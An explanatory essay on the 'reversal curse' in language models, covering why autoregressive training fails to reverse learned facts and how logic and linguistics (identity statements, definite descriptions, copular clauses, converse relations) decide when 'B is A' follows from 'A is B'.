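# When "A is B" Implies "B is A": Judging Whether a Language Model Has Failed to Reverse a Fact

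## The reversal test and the dispute over its logic

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. It can learn a fact from a sentence like "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" and still fail to supply the name when someone asks who the first woman to travel to space was. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named this effect and presented it as a failure of elementary logic. Within days, readers objected that English sentences of the form "A is B" often do not imply "B is A". Judging either position requires knowing what a model learns from a sentence.

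### How a model learns a fact

Most current language models are autoregressive, which means they generate text from left to right and predict each token, a word or a fragment of a word, only from the text before it. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model is trained on an enormous quantity of text. At every position in a passage, it gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The model treats the probability of a passage as the product p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on, and training increases that product.

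In the Tereshkova sentence, the name comes before the word "space", so the adjustment at that word makes the description more probable after the name. Nothing about space comes before "Valentina", so the sentence never trains the model to predict the name from the description.

Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, work out the consequence for a very small model, building on an earlier proof by Zhu and colleagues. The training text is just the two tokens A B. For each token, the model has a separate list that scores every token that could come next, with higher scores meaning higher probability. All scores start at zero. Training on A B raises B's score in A's list and lowers the other scores there. It doesn't change B's list, because the model is never trained to predict what follows B. The probability of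 B after A therefore climbs towards 1, while the probability of A after B stays at one divided by the vocabulary size, the same as a blind guess, however long training lasts.

A full-sized model uses the same weights for both directions rather than keeping its scores in separate lists, so training on one direction could in principle help the other. Only experiment can settle whether it does. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that models reverse accurately only when training explicitly requires them to predict the first-named item. Even then, the paper's measurements fit a model that stores the two directions as separate entries better than one that stores a single fact readable from either end.

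After pretraining, developers and researchers often fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. For an autoregressive model, fine-tuning usually keeps the same next-token objective and changes the same weights. It matters here because the experimenter controls the training text. Outsiders cannot say exactly which sentences a commercial model was pretrained on, but an experimenter can invent a composer, write every sentence about that composer in one order, fine-tune the model on those sentences and then test it in the other order.

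A fact can also reach a model through the prompt, the text a user supplies when asking. Such in-context information does not change the model's weights, but the model can use it for every prediction until the conversation ends. Reversal is easy under these conditions. Berglund and colleagues put a statement in the prompt in one order, together with three worked examples of the task, and asked for it in the other. They tested four sizes of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, in both directions. Accuracy was 100% in seven of the eight cases and about 97% in the eighth, which involved the smallest model. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, later put the whole training set into the prompt of a much newer model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. It reversed the facts almost perfectly, whereas fine-tuning on the same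 facts left its reversal accuracy near zero.

The two routes can mix in a single conversation. GPT-4 had trouble naming Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, but one reader of the original work reported that it usually named Tom Cruise if the user first told it to list celebrities and their mothers. The model then wrote the fact out in its familiar order, which put the fact in the context. Jeon and colleagues accordingly treat prompting and step-by-step reasoning as a separate problem, because these methods help a model work with evidence already in its context but do not guarantee that it can retrieve the fact from its weights.

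### What the reversal curse is

The reversal curse is the finding that training a language model on a fact in one order does not make it better at producing the fact in the other order. For the Tereshkova sentence, "Who was Valentina Tereshkova?" is the forward question, because it gives the item named first in training and asks for the second. "Who was the first woman to travel to space?" is the reverse question. The curse concerns facts stored in the model's weights, and a model that shows it may still easily reverse anything in its prompt.

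"Does not become better" is a stronger claim than "gives the wrong answer". Berglund and colleagues define the effect as occurring when a model, given the description, assigns the correct name no higher a probability than a random name. A model could fail to answer "Tereshkova" and still give her name a higher probability than a random one, in which case it would not meet their definition.

### The identity argument and its rewording

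Berglund and colleagues called this a failure of logic because identity is symmetric. If "A is B" is true, then A = B, so B = A and "B is A" is also true. Anyone who accepts that Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space must therefore accept that the first woman to travel to space was Tereshkova. On this view, a model that learns the first sentence but cannot produce the second has missed a very short deduction. The failure cannot be explained by a general inability to make this inference, since the model makes it readily when the first sentence is in the prompt.

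The argument assumes that "is" in the training sentence means "=", and that if a model fails to produce a sentence, it has failed to deduce it.

Berglund and colleagues weakened their claim about logic between versions of their abstract. The abstract circulating in September 2023, which they also posted on LessWrong, a discussion site with many readers in AI safety, said that models "exhibit a basic failure of logical deduction" and described the results on celebrities and their parents in similar terms. The final abstract, from 2024, contains neither phrase. It makes the weaker claim that models do not generalise a common pattern in their training text, and it adds that models can deduce the reverse when the fact appears in-context. The example also changed, from "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany" in early versions to one about Tereshkova in the paper published at ICLR, a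 machine-learning conference.

The body of the paper changed much less. The final version's introduction still offers the "basic failure of logical deduction" as "one perspective", treats "A is B" as equivalent to "A=B", and appeals to the symmetry of identity. A later section still calls the reversed statements logically equivalent to the originals. The introduction does describe the link to deduction as "a simplification of the full picture", but that sentence was already in the 2023 LessWrong text, so it was not a concession to critics.

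It also concerns only the second assumption. The authors argue that nobody can test directly what a model has deduced. Training rewards a model for predicting what people would write, and so rewards truth only to the extent that people write true things. A model might therefore in some sense have drawn the inference and still not show it when asked. For this reason they add an argument that doesn't depend on deduction. People vary the order of their sentences, and a text that says "Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" will often go on to mention "the first woman in space, Valentina Tereshkova". A good learner should pick up this regularity from the vast number of such pairs in its training text, and after seeing a new fact in one order should raise the probability of the other, but the models they tested did not. This second argument is about patterns in writing, so it would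 hold even if the appeal to identity failed, but it doesn't settle what "is" means.

### The objection from the meaning of "is"

Critics disputed that first assumption. A commenter on LessWrong asked how the result could be a basic failure of deduction when "the apple is red" does not imply "red is the apple", and "Ben is swimming" does not imply "swimming is Ben". Another looked through ten of their own recent tweets containing "A is B" and counted ten different meanings of "is", most of which can't be reversed. For instance, a white horse is a horse, but it would be wrong to say that a horse is a white horse.

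Language Log's *The Reversal Curse* (2023), a linguistics blog post, took the finding as an argument for combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning. The first commenter raised the same complaint, replying that "Socrates is a man" places Socrates in a group, that membership in a group does not reverse, and that one could defend the models' behaviour as "proper caution". If most sentences of this form cannot be reversed, a learner is right not to reverse them.

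This criticism is correct about the slogan but much weaker against the experiments. "A is B" does not entail "B is A" by its form alone, and a model that reversed every such sentence would produce a lot of nonsense. But the test sentences in the main experiment pair an invented name with a description meant to fit exactly one person, such as "the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". There the reversal seems to hold, unlike in "the apple is red". Other commenters on Language Log made this point, noting that Germany had only one ninth chancellor and that the word "the" is a strong sign that the sentence states an identity. That sign still needs some care because, as another commenter observed, Scholz is the ninth chancellor only if the count starts in 1949, and a count from 1871 gives Friedrich Ebert.

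The idea of caution has a second difficulty, which Berglund and colleagues raised in reply to a similar comment. If a model were unsure whether a sentence reverses, it should give the right name a somewhat higher probability, but they detected no increase. They added that even a relation that plainly does not reverse should have some effect in the other direction. If A is the mother of B, then B probably knows A and is certainly related to A, so mentioning B should raise the probability of A's name. The models showed no sign of that either, which makes it hard to explain their failure as caution.

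After reading the experiment, the LessWrong critic who had brought up the apple conceded that people would reverse the sentence about the composer, that they would be right to, and that a good enough model should manage it too. The critic still denied that the missing ability was logic, arguing that people rely on a very large number of specific patterns, such as what a composer is, what a chancellor is and what names look like, rather than matching a sentence to "A is B" and flipping it. Someone who hears "mighty is the king of the elves" does not conclude that the king's name is Mighty. After this exchange, the two sides agreed that the model ought to answer the composer question and disagreed only about what to conclude about the model from its failure to answer.

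The objection has since appeared in the research literature. In *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025) quote the identity argument and reply that natural-language sentences are "rarely reversible". In their example, "a mental illness is the same as a physical illness" makes a different point from "a physical illness is the same as a mental illness". The two sentences do convey different things, but this does little to excuse a model that fails the Tereshkova question, where a change of emphasis doesn't change the answer. They also accept that it may be reasonable to expect truly symmetric knowledge to reverse.

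Some researchers have revised the definition instead. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) describes the original concept as "somewhat ambiguously defined" and restates it for any relation R between a and b. The reverse question then uses the converse relation, so "parent of" becomes "child of". Jeon and colleagues do the same and warn that the "A is B" shorthand can mislead, because when the original fact does not support the reversed question, swapping the terms may test whether a model reverses facts it shouldn't. Other papers still use the older reading. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) lists the curse under logic, as a failure to infer an "equivalent" statement. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) call it a failure in "very simple logical reasoning" and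 give the example of inferring "Bob's wife is Alice" from "Alice's husband is Bob". That inference depends on what marriage means and does not follow from the symmetry of identity alone.

### Three questions in one

Much of the disagreement comes from running three questions together.

Whether "B is A" follows from "A is B" depends on the sentence's meaning, regardless of how a model behaves. The reversal follows for "Tereshkova was the first woman in space" but not for "Socrates is a man".

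A reverse question can have more than one correct answer. If Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother, then Tom Cruise must be her child. But if she had several sons, "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" would have several correct answers, and a test that accepts only one name would mark some of them as errors.

Berglund and colleagues say that text would lead a good predictor to give the reversed answer, because people tend to write a fact in both orders. But the LessWrong critic argued that if a model has seen "A is B" many times and never "B is A", the absence is evidence that people do not write the fact that way.

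## Telling identity statements from other uses of "is"

English uses "is" for at least two kinds of claim. In an identity statement, two expressions refer to the same thing, as in "Cicero is Tully", which gives two names for one Roman orator. In predication, a speaker attributes a property to a thing or puts it in a class, as in "the apple is red" or "Socrates is a man". In 1919 the philosopher Bertrand Russell called it "a disgrace to the human race" to use one word for both, a remark Geist quotes at the start of *Predication and Equation in Copular Sentences*. Only an identity statement guarantees that "B is A" follows from "A is B". Before concluding that a model has failed to reverse a fact, an evaluator therefore has to show that the training sentence stated an identity.

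### A procedure for sorting sentences

Grammar settles many cases, but some depend on facts about the world. These steps work for most sentences of the form "A is B":

1. Set aside any outer frame, such as "Tom believes that" or "it is not true that". Swapping terms inside a frame can fail even when the bare sentence reverses.
2. Look at B. If it is an adjective, a verb form or a place ("red", "swimming", "from Seattle"), the sentence gives A a property and does not reverse.
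3. If B is "a" plus a noun, the sentence puts A in a class. If A is itself a whole class, as in "all dogs are animals", the sentence puts one class inside another. Neither kind reverses.
4. If A and B are both names, the sentence is an identity statement and reverses.
5. If one is a name and the other a description such as "the winner", ask whether exactly one thing fits the description in the situation the sentence is about. If so, the sentence reverses, whichever of the two comes first. If several things fit, treat it as class membership.

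A rough check is to replace "is" with "is the very same thing as", or "is the very same person as" for people. "Cicero is the very same person as Tully" keeps the original meaning, while "the apple is the very same thing as red" makes no sense.

The table applies the procedure. In the logical forms, ∃x means "there is something, x, such that", ∀y means "for everything, y", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". A capital letter stands for a property or class and a small letter for an individual, so Ms means "Socrates is a man". For simplicity, the form for the apple treats "the apple" as a name.

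| Kind of sentence | Example | Logical form | Swapped sentence | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity between names | Cicero is Tully | c = t | Tully is Cicero | Yes |
| Name plus definite description | Tereshkova was the first woman in space | ∃x(Fx ∧ ∀y(Fy → y = x) ∧ t = x) | The first woman in space was Tereshkova | Yes |
| Specification | The winner is John | ∃x(Wx ∧ ∀y(Wy → y = x) ∧ x = j) | John is the winner | Yes |
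| Property | The apple is red | Ra | The red thing is the apple | No: a fire engine is red too |
| Class membership | Socrates is a man | Ms | The man is Socrates | No: Plato is a man too |
| Class inclusion | All dogs are animals | ∀x(Dx → Ax) | All animals are dogs | No: a cat is an animal |

### What "the" contributes

A definite description is a phrase, such as "the first woman in space", that is meant to fit exactly one thing. Russell's *On Denoting* (1905) proposed the analysis that later work either builds on or disputes. In one of his examples, if x was "the father of Charles II", then x fathered Charles II and nobody else did. The word "the" adds the second condition.

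The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptions* (2004) breaks Russell's reading of "the F is G" into three claims: there is an F, at most one thing is F, and something that is F is G. The same analysis applies when the description follows "is". Russell expands "Scott was the author of *Waverley*" to "One and only one entity wrote *Waverley*, and Scott was identical with that one."

The Tereshkova sentence expands in the same way. Let F stand for being the first woman in space. The sentence is true if there is some x for which three things hold:

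1. x is F.
2. Anyone who is F is x.
3. Tereshkova = x.

Reversing the sentence requires changing only the third line. Identity is symmetric, so "Tereshkova = x" gives "x = Tereshkova", and the three lines now mean "the first woman in space was Tereshkova". The second and third lines also determine the answer to the reverse question, because together they imply that anyone who was the first woman in space must be Tereshkova.

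"Tereshkova was a cosmonaut" has no counterpart to the second line. Russell would give it the simple form "x was a cosmonaut", with Tereshkova as x. One can also write it as an identity, "there is some cosmonaut x, and Tereshkova = x", but swapping the terms gives only "some cosmonaut was Tereshkova", which is true but says little. Yuri Gagarin was also a cosmonaut, so "the cosmonaut was Tereshkova" does not follow, and "Who was a cosmonaut?" has many correct answers. The difference between the two sentences comes from uniqueness, not from the word "is".

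Philosophers have disputed Russell's account since 1950, when P. F. Strawson objected to how it treats descriptions that fit nothing. Russell counted "the present king of France is bald" as false, and Strawson held that it was neither true nor false. The disagreement doesn't affect reversal, because an inference is valid if its conclusion is true whenever its premise is, and if "Tereshkova was the first woman in space" is true, somebody fits the description.

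A more relevant challenge is to the idea that "the" implies uniqueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers and linguists think "the" and "a" have the same literal meaning, and that listeners work out from context that a speaker has one particular thing in mind. On this view, the reversal doesn't follow from the word "the" alone. That makes little difference for Tereshkova, because "first" allows only one person anyway, barring a tie. It matters more for an invented sentence such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", which Berglund and colleagues used for fine-tuning. Two people can compose a piece together, so "the" is the reader's main evidence that Hawthorne worked alone. A reader asked who composed the piece would still be right to answer "Hawthorne", but the inference depends a little on how people normally use "the".

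### General statements and the rules of conversion

Logicians have studied conversion, the swapping of a statement's subject and predicate, since antiquity, mostly in statements about classes. Aristotle set out rules for it in *Prior Analytics*.

"No B is A" converts to "no A is B". Aristotle proves this by supposing the opposite. If some A, call it C, were a B, then C would be a B that is also an A, which contradicts "no B is A". "Some B is A" converts to "some A is B", because a single thing that belongs to both classes makes both statements true.

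"Every B is A" does not imply "every A is B". Aristotle allowed only the weaker conclusion that some A is B, so "all dogs are animals" yields "some animals are dogs". Even this inference requires that at least one dog exists. Russell read "all men are mortal" as "if anything is a man, it is mortal", which would remain true if there were no men. On that reading, "all unicorns have horns" can be true while "some horned things are unicorns" is false.

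"Some B is not A" does not imply "Some A is not B." Aristotle's counterexample is that some animals are not men, but every man is an animal.

Under these rules, a sentence can reverse without being an identity statement. "No reptile is a mammal" doesn't equate two things, yet "no mammal is a reptile" follows from it. Other sentences support only a weaker reversal, which a plain "yes" or "no" can leave out. "Socrates is a man" implies "some man is Socrates", and "all dogs are animals" implies "some animals are dogs". A model that produced either of these weaker sentences would be correct, and would go wrong only if it dropped the "some".

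### Changing the order without changing the claim

Linguists call "be" the copula and sentences built around it copular clauses. *The pseudo-cleft construction in English* (Higgins, 1973) introduced the usual classification, which has four classes. A predicational clause describes its subject ("the speaker is an expert"). A specificational clause starts with a description and then supplies what fits it ("the winner is John"). An equative clause joins two expressions that each refer to something ("Cicero is Tully"). An identificational clause starts with a pointing word ("this is Susan").

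These labels don't correspond exactly to the logical ones. Mueller (2009) reproduces a list of predicational examples from the linguist Line Mikkelsen that includes both "Sylvia is the architect on that project" and "Sylvia is an architect". By that standard, the Tereshkova sentence is predicational too, but it still reverses. If Tereshkova has the property of being the one and only first woman in space, then the first woman in space is Tereshkova. So a critic who shows that a sentence is predicational in the linguists' sense hasn't shown that it fails to reverse, because that depends on whether the description fits only one thing.

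Specificational clauses, such as "the winner is John", are the clearest case in which changing the order doesn't change the claim. Mikkelsen (2004), in *Specifying Who*, argues from Danish and English that this sentence and "John is the winner" have the same core, a referring expression ("John") combined with a predicate ("the winner"). The usual order makes the referring expression the subject, and the inverted order makes the predicate the subject. Mikkelsen explains that speakers invert the order because they like to mention familiar material before new material. If people have been talking about who won, "the winner" is familiar and "John" is new.

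The difference shows up in which questions each sentence can answer. *The syntax of nominal copular clauses* (Heycock, Hartmann and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two questions. If someone asks "Who was the culprit?", you can answer "John was the culprit" or "The culprit was John", stressing "John" in both. If someone asks "What was John?", meaning whether he was the culprit or the victim, you can answer "John was the culprit", now stressing "culprit", but "The culprit was John" doesn't work, even though both sentences are true in exactly the same circumstances.

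Linguists disagree about how to analyse the inverted order. Mikkelsen derives it from an ordinary predication, while others treat it as a kind of equation. Pronoun choice is evidence against the simplest version of the equation view. When someone says "the winner is Anne Smith" and a listener disagrees, the natural reply is "no, it's Beate Jones", not "she's Beate Jones", which suggests that "the winner" isn't referring to a woman in the ordinary way. On either account, reversing the sentence preserves its claim, because an inverted predication makes the same claim in both orders and an equation is symmetric.

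Inversion also has limits, which match the logic fairly well. "A cosmonaut was Tereshkova" sounds wrong to most English speakers, whereas "the first woman in space was Tereshkova" sounds natural. The match isn't exact, since "a side effect of the treatment is baldness" also sounds natural but doesn't imply that baldness is the only side effect. The naturalness of a reversed sentence is therefore weak evidence that it follows from the original.

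### Where the wording misleads

The article after "is" is the best single clue to what a sentence means, as the commenters on Language Log noticed. Aristotle had already noted that "pleasure is good" and "pleasure is the good" are different claims, and warned that proving one requires different terms from proving the other.

But speakers often use "the" when several things fit. Russell counted "the inhabitant of London" as a definite description because of its form, although it describes no particular person. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a driver says that after an accident "the ambulance" took her to "the hospital", where she waited for "the doctor". Listeners don't take her to mean that only one hospital exists. Someone who calls Lufthansa "the German airline" means that it is the most important German airline. "Russell was the author of *Principia Mathematica*" sounds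 like an identity statement, but Russell wrote the book with Alfred North Whitehead. Weissweiler and colleagues add "orange is the new black", which means that orange has become fashionable. People wouldn't restate it as "black is the old orange".

The opposite mistake is to miss a unique description because it lacks "the". "Sylvia is mayor of Seattle" reverses because Seattle has only one mayor at a time. Possessives may or may not be unique descriptions. "My mother" normally fits one person, but "my friend" usually doesn't. Most Slavic and Asian languages have no articles, so a reader classifying Russian or Chinese test sentences has to rely on context and knowledge of the subject.

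Reversing a negated sentence can change its meaning even when the description is a good one. *Mistaken Identities* (Heycock, 2026) discusses sentences such as "seven is not the largest prime number", which is true because there is no largest prime. The reversed sentence, "the largest prime number is not seven", suggests that a largest prime exists and is some other number. "He isn't the only fish in the sea" has the same problem when reversed, since it means that there are plenty of others.

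Some descriptions fit only one thing at a time, but different things at different times. "Joe Biden is the president of the United States" was true in 2023, and so was its reverse. If a model learned that sentence in 2023 and gives another name when asked in 2026 who the president is, it has not failed to reverse the fact, because both directions must refer to the same date. Tense can also mislead people. A Language Log commenter pointed out that "Who was the 46th president?", asked while Biden was in office, would send many people searching through former presidents. "The first woman in space" avoids this difficulty because it will always describe the same person.

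A numbered title such as "the ninth chancellor of Germany" identifies one person only if speaker and listener agree on where the count starts. One person can also have two numbers. Grover Cleveland was both the 22nd and the 24th president of the United States, and on one list of Weimar-era chancellors, one man was both the 12th and the 20th. The forward question, "Which president was Cleveland?", therefore has two answers, but the reverse question, "Who was the 22nd president?", still has only one.

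### Beliefs and mistaken identity

If Cicero is Tully, then whatever is true of Cicero is true of Tully, so either name can generally replace the other in a sentence. The standard exception is a report of what someone believes. In an example that another Language Log commenter recalled from the philosophical literature, Tom may believe that Tully denounced Catiline, a Roman conspirator, without believing that Cicero did, because Tom doesn't know they were the same man.

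In Russell's version, King George IV wanted to know whether Scott was the author of *Waverley*. Scott was, so replacing "the author of *Waverley*" with "Scott" gives the absurd result that the king wanted to know whether Scott was Scott. Russell solves this with the expansion given earlier, which turns the king's question into whether one and only one person wrote *Waverley* and Scott was that person. The phrase "the author of *Waverley*" no longer appears in the question, so there is nothing for "Scott" to replace.

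Both puzzles are about replacing one expression with another, which a tester can confuse with changing the order of two expressions. If a model learns that Cicero denounced Catiline and is then asked about Tully, it also needs to know that Cicero was Tully, and it may answer wrongly because it doesn't know that. A clean reversal test keeps the same two expressions and changes only which one the question supplies.

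But the order of the names can matter when the sentence reports a belief. Heycock describes a party at which Jean, a long-lost cousin, walks up to Susannah, hands her flowers for her ninetieth birthday and congratulates her on looking so young. It is actually the birthday of Susannah's mother, Matilda. Jean thought Susannah was Matilda, but it may well be false that Jean thought Matilda was Susannah, since Jean might not have noticed Matilda at all. The first name refers to the woman Jean was looking at, and the second gives who Jean took that woman to be.

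Statements about acting and dreams can also change meaning when their terms are swapped. Heycock and colleagues' examples include "Sean Connery is James Bond", said of a film role, and "in her dream, she was Michelle Obama". So a sentence with referring expressions on both sides of "is" is not always an identity statement. These exceptions do little to excuse a model that fails on the Tereshkova sentence, because that sentence reports a plain fact and doesn't involve anyone playing a part or mistaking one person for another.

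### Similarity, emphasis and truth

Weissweiler and colleagues hold that sentences in natural language rarely reverse, and they cite two works from the 1970s in support. In one, from 1977, the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that "a is like b" is not in general equivalent to "b is like a". People usually say that a son resembles his father, or that an ellipse is like a circle, rather than the reverse, because they tend to choose the more prominent or typical thing as the standard of comparison. The order can also change the meaning. "A man is like a tree" suggests that people have roots, while "a tree is like a man" suggests that a tree has a life history.

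The other work is by the linguist Leonard Talmy, who studied in 1975 how sentences present one thing as the figure, the item of interest, and another as the background. "The bicycle is near the church" is a normal way to tell someone where the bicycle is. "The church is near the bicycle" is odd, because people don't usually use a bicycle to locate a church.

A difference in emphasis, rather than truth, explains some of these examples better than others. One test is to assert one order while denying the other. "The bicycle is near the church, but the church is not near the bicycle" is a contradiction, so the two orders have the same truth conditions and differ only in emphasis. "A man is like a tree, but a tree is not like a man" is not clearly a contradiction, because each half may concern different features. Tversky's argument is therefore about more than emphasis. It shows that "is like"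 does not express a symmetric relation in ordinary use. Since likeness is not identity, this does not affect the symmetry of identity.

Their own example, "a mental illness is the same as a physical illness", usually means that people should take mental illness as seriously as they already take physical illness. Although it is worded like an identity statement, it can hardly mean that depression and influenza are one illness. As in Tversky's examples, the second term is the standard of comparison, so swapping the terms makes mental illness the standard.

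They also report that 2 + 2 = 4 and 4 = 2 + 2 mean different things to people who use equations to communicate, and that language models learn the preference for one order. The first reads as the result of a sum and the second as a way of breaking up a number. But it would be a contradiction to accept one and reject the other. It is likewise a contradiction to say "Tereshkova was the first woman in space, but the first woman in space was not Tereshkova", whatever the two halves emphasise.

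Emphasis may still help explain why a model fails. Writers choose the order of a fact to suit what their readers already know, so one order may appear in text much more often than the other.

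## Working out what follows when the terms of a relation are swapped

"Ana is the mother of Ben" can count as an identity statement, with "Ana" and "the mother of Ben" as its two terms. Read that way, it reverses to "the mother of Ben is Ana". But the sentence also relates two people, and researchers who reverse a fact often exchange the people instead. That can mean any of three things:

1. Swapping the names under the same relation, which gives "Ben is the mother of Ana".
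2. Stating the converse, which gives "Ben has Ana as a mother".
3. Inferring a single answer, which gives "Ana, and nobody else, is the mother of Ben".

Papers on the reversal curse rely on all three inferences. *Improving LLMs' Learning for Coreference Resolution* (2025), which is about identifying expressions in a text that refer to the same thing, describes the curse as a failure to understand that identity is symmetric, meaning that its terms can be swapped. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* defines the curse through the converse. A test that asks "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" and accepts only one name works only if there is a single answer. Each inference is valid under a different condition, so anyone who claims that a model failed to reverse a fact needs to specify which inference it missed.

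The examples use an invented family. Ana is the mother of Ben and Carla and has no other children. Ben is older than Carla. "Mother" means the woman who gave birth, so nobody has more than one. These facts don't establish either child's sex, though the names may suggest that Ben is male and Carla is female.

R(a, b) means that the subject a stands in the relation R to the object b. If M means "is the mother of", the two facts are M(Ana, Ben) and M(Ana, Carla).

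### Swapping the names under the same relation

The step from R(a, b) to R(b, a) is valid only if R is symmetric:

∀x∀y(R(x, y) → R(y, x))

If R is symmetric, R(b, a) follows from R(a, b), because the formula covers every pair and therefore gives R(a, b) → R(b, a). Without symmetry, this inference can fail. One countermodel, a situation in which the starting fact is true and the conclusion is false, is enough to show this. The family is a countermodel because M(Ana, Ben) is true and M(Ben, Ana) is false. "Is a sibling of" is symmetric, so "Ben is a sibling of Carla" implies "Carla is a sibling of Ben."

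When a relation isn't symmetric, the swapped statement may be false or merely undetermined. "Mother of" makes it false, because nobody is the mother of their own mother. Logicians call such a relation asymmetric:

∀x∀y(R(x, y) → ¬R(y, x))

"Admires" is neither symmetric nor asymmetric. If Ben admires Carla, Carla may or may not admire Ben.

Sorting a relation into one of these groups can require knowing facts about the world as well as what the word means. Russell's *Introduction to Mathematical Philosophy* (1919) contrasts "spouse", which is symmetric, with "husband", which Russell counted as asymmetric. Two men can now marry in many countries, and each is then the other's husband, so "husband of" now belongs in the same group as "admires".

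Identity is one of many symmetric relations, so B = A follows from A = B. That inference doesn't justify swapping Ana and Ben in a statement that relates them in some other way.

### Stating the same fact from the other side

The converse of R, written R⁻¹, is the relation that holds from b to a whenever R holds from a to b:

R⁻¹(b, a) ↔ R(a, b)

The sign ↔ means "if and only if". The step from R(a, b) to R⁻¹(b, a) follows directly from this definition, so it is valid for every relation. English can always express the converse, though not always in a single word. "Wrote" becomes "was written by", and "is the mother of" becomes "has as a mother". A symmetric relation, such as "is a sibling of", is its own converse, so stating the converse and swapping the names produce the same sentence.

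A many-to-one fact can be reversed, though people often claim it cannot. The relation "has as a mother" is many-to-one, because each child has one mother but several children can share her. If Ben and Carla both have Ana as a mother, the converses "Ana is the mother of Ben" and "Ana is the mother of Carla" are both true. The only difference is that "Who has Ana as a mother?" has two correct answers instead of one.

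The overstatement may come from mathematics, where a function has an inverse function only if no two inputs share an output. Squaring has no inverse function over the positive and negative numbers, because 2 and −2 both have the square 4. But it still has a converse relation, and "4 is the square of 2" and "4 is the square of −2" are both true.

Database editors run into the same distinction. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Create condition for properties to declare inverse relationship properties* is a feature request for Wikidata, a free database of facts that volunteers maintain. It proposed that the software fill in converses automatically, but not for "instance of", because the entry for a class would then contain too many statements about its members, even though all of them would be true.

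### Why "son of" is not the converse of "mother of"

People often make mistakes by choosing the wrong word for the converse. Semantic MediaWiki's *Inverse Properties*, a guide to software for storing structured facts in a wiki, warns that the inverse of "father of" is "has male parent", not "son of". "Son of" is wrong because it specifies the child's sex, which "father of" leaves open, and omits the parent's.

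Someone is a son of Ana if two things are true:

Son(x, Ana) ↔ Child(x, Ana) ∧ Male(x)

"Ben is a son of Ana" does not follow from "Ana is the mother of Ben" alone, because Ben could be a girl with that nickname. The first sentence would then be false and the second true. The inference is valid if we add the fact that Ben is male.

"Ana is the mother of Ben" implies "Ben is a child of Ana", but the second sentence contains less information. It doesn't specify whether Ana is the mother or the father, so reversing it gives only "Ana is a parent of Ben". The exact converse, "Ben has Ana as a mother", keeps that information, so reversing it gives the original sentence.

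*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* pairs "a is the mother of b" with "b is the offspring of a" when it discusses what GPT-4 understands, but its example question asks for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The difference doesn't matter there because the answer, Tom Cruise, is well known to be a man. If the child were an invented person, a question about a "son" would be fair only if the training text established the child's sex. The same problem affects the example inference that Ma and colleagues use, from "Alice's husband is Bob" to "Bob's wife is Alice". The first sentence implies that Alice is Bob's spouse, but not that she is a woman and therefore his wife.

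The table applies these rules to the family. The last two rows each assume an extra fact.

| Original fact | Reversed statement | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana is the mother of Ben | Ben is the mother of Ana | False | "Mother of" is asymmetric |
| Ana is the mother of Ben | Ben has Ana as a mother | True | Exact converse |
| Ana is the mother of Ben | Ben is a child of Ana | True | Follows from the converse, with some detail lost |
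| Ana is the mother of Ben | Ben is a son of Ana | Undetermined | Nothing settles Ben's sex |
| Ana is the mother of Ben | Ben is the only child of Ana | False | Carla is also Ana's child |
| Ben is a sibling of Carla | Carla is a sibling of Ben | True | "Sibling of" is symmetric |
| Carla is a sister of Ben | Ben is a sister of Carla | Undetermined | Nothing settles Ben's sex |
| Ben admires Carla | Carla admires Ben | Undetermined | "Admires" is neither symmetric nor asymmetric |

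### When the reverse question has one answer

The reverse question gives b and asks who stands in the relation R to it. To infer from R(a, b) that a is the one correct answer, a reader needs to know that each object has at most one subject:

∀x∀y∀z((R(x, z) ∧ R(y, z)) → x = y)

In words, if x and y both stand in R to the same thing, x and y are the same. Now suppose that R(a, b) is true and that some c also stands in R to b. The condition gives c = a. Anything that answers the question is therefore a, which is the conclusion wanted:

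∀x(R(x, b) → x = a)

"Mother of" meets the condition, so "Ana is the mother of Ben" implies that "Who is Ben's mother?" has the single answer "Ana". "Has as a mother" doesn't meet it, because Ben and Carla are different people who both have Ana as a mother.

A relation can fail the condition in general even when a particular question has only one answer. If Ben were Ana's only child, "Who has Ana as a mother?" would have one answer, but a reader who knew only that Ben's mother is Ana could not work that out. The reader could conclude only that Ben is an answer. That conclusion restates the converse, so it is valid for every relation. A many-to-one relation can therefore excuse a model for answering "Carla", but not for giving Ben's name no higher probability than a stranger's.

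A question has a single answer only if exactly one thing fits the description, which is the same uniqueness that Russell took the word "the" to add. "Ana is the mother of Ben" therefore also works as an identity statement, because Ben has only one mother, but "Ben is the child of Ana" does not if Ana has two children.

In *Introduction to Mathematical Philosophy*, Russell describes the condition as a round trip. A trip from Ana to either of her children and then to that child's mother always ends at Ana, but a trip from Ben to Ana and then to one of her children may end at Carla.

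Researchers often impose the stricter requirement that the relation be one-to-one. The experiment in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* matches every invented name to exactly one description and every description to exactly one name. Ma and colleagues define the task with the same restriction. A one-to-one relation guarantees a single reverse answer, but so does a one-to-many relation. "Mother of" is one-to-many, and the reverse questions about Ben and Carla each have one answer, the same person.

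In a one-to-one relation, the forward question has a single answer as well. "Who is Ana the mother of?" has two correct answers, which makes it awkward to compare a model's accuracy in the two directions. That is a good reason to use one-to-one facts in an experiment that makes this comparison, but one-to-many facts are also acceptable if the aim is only to judge whether a reverse question is fair.

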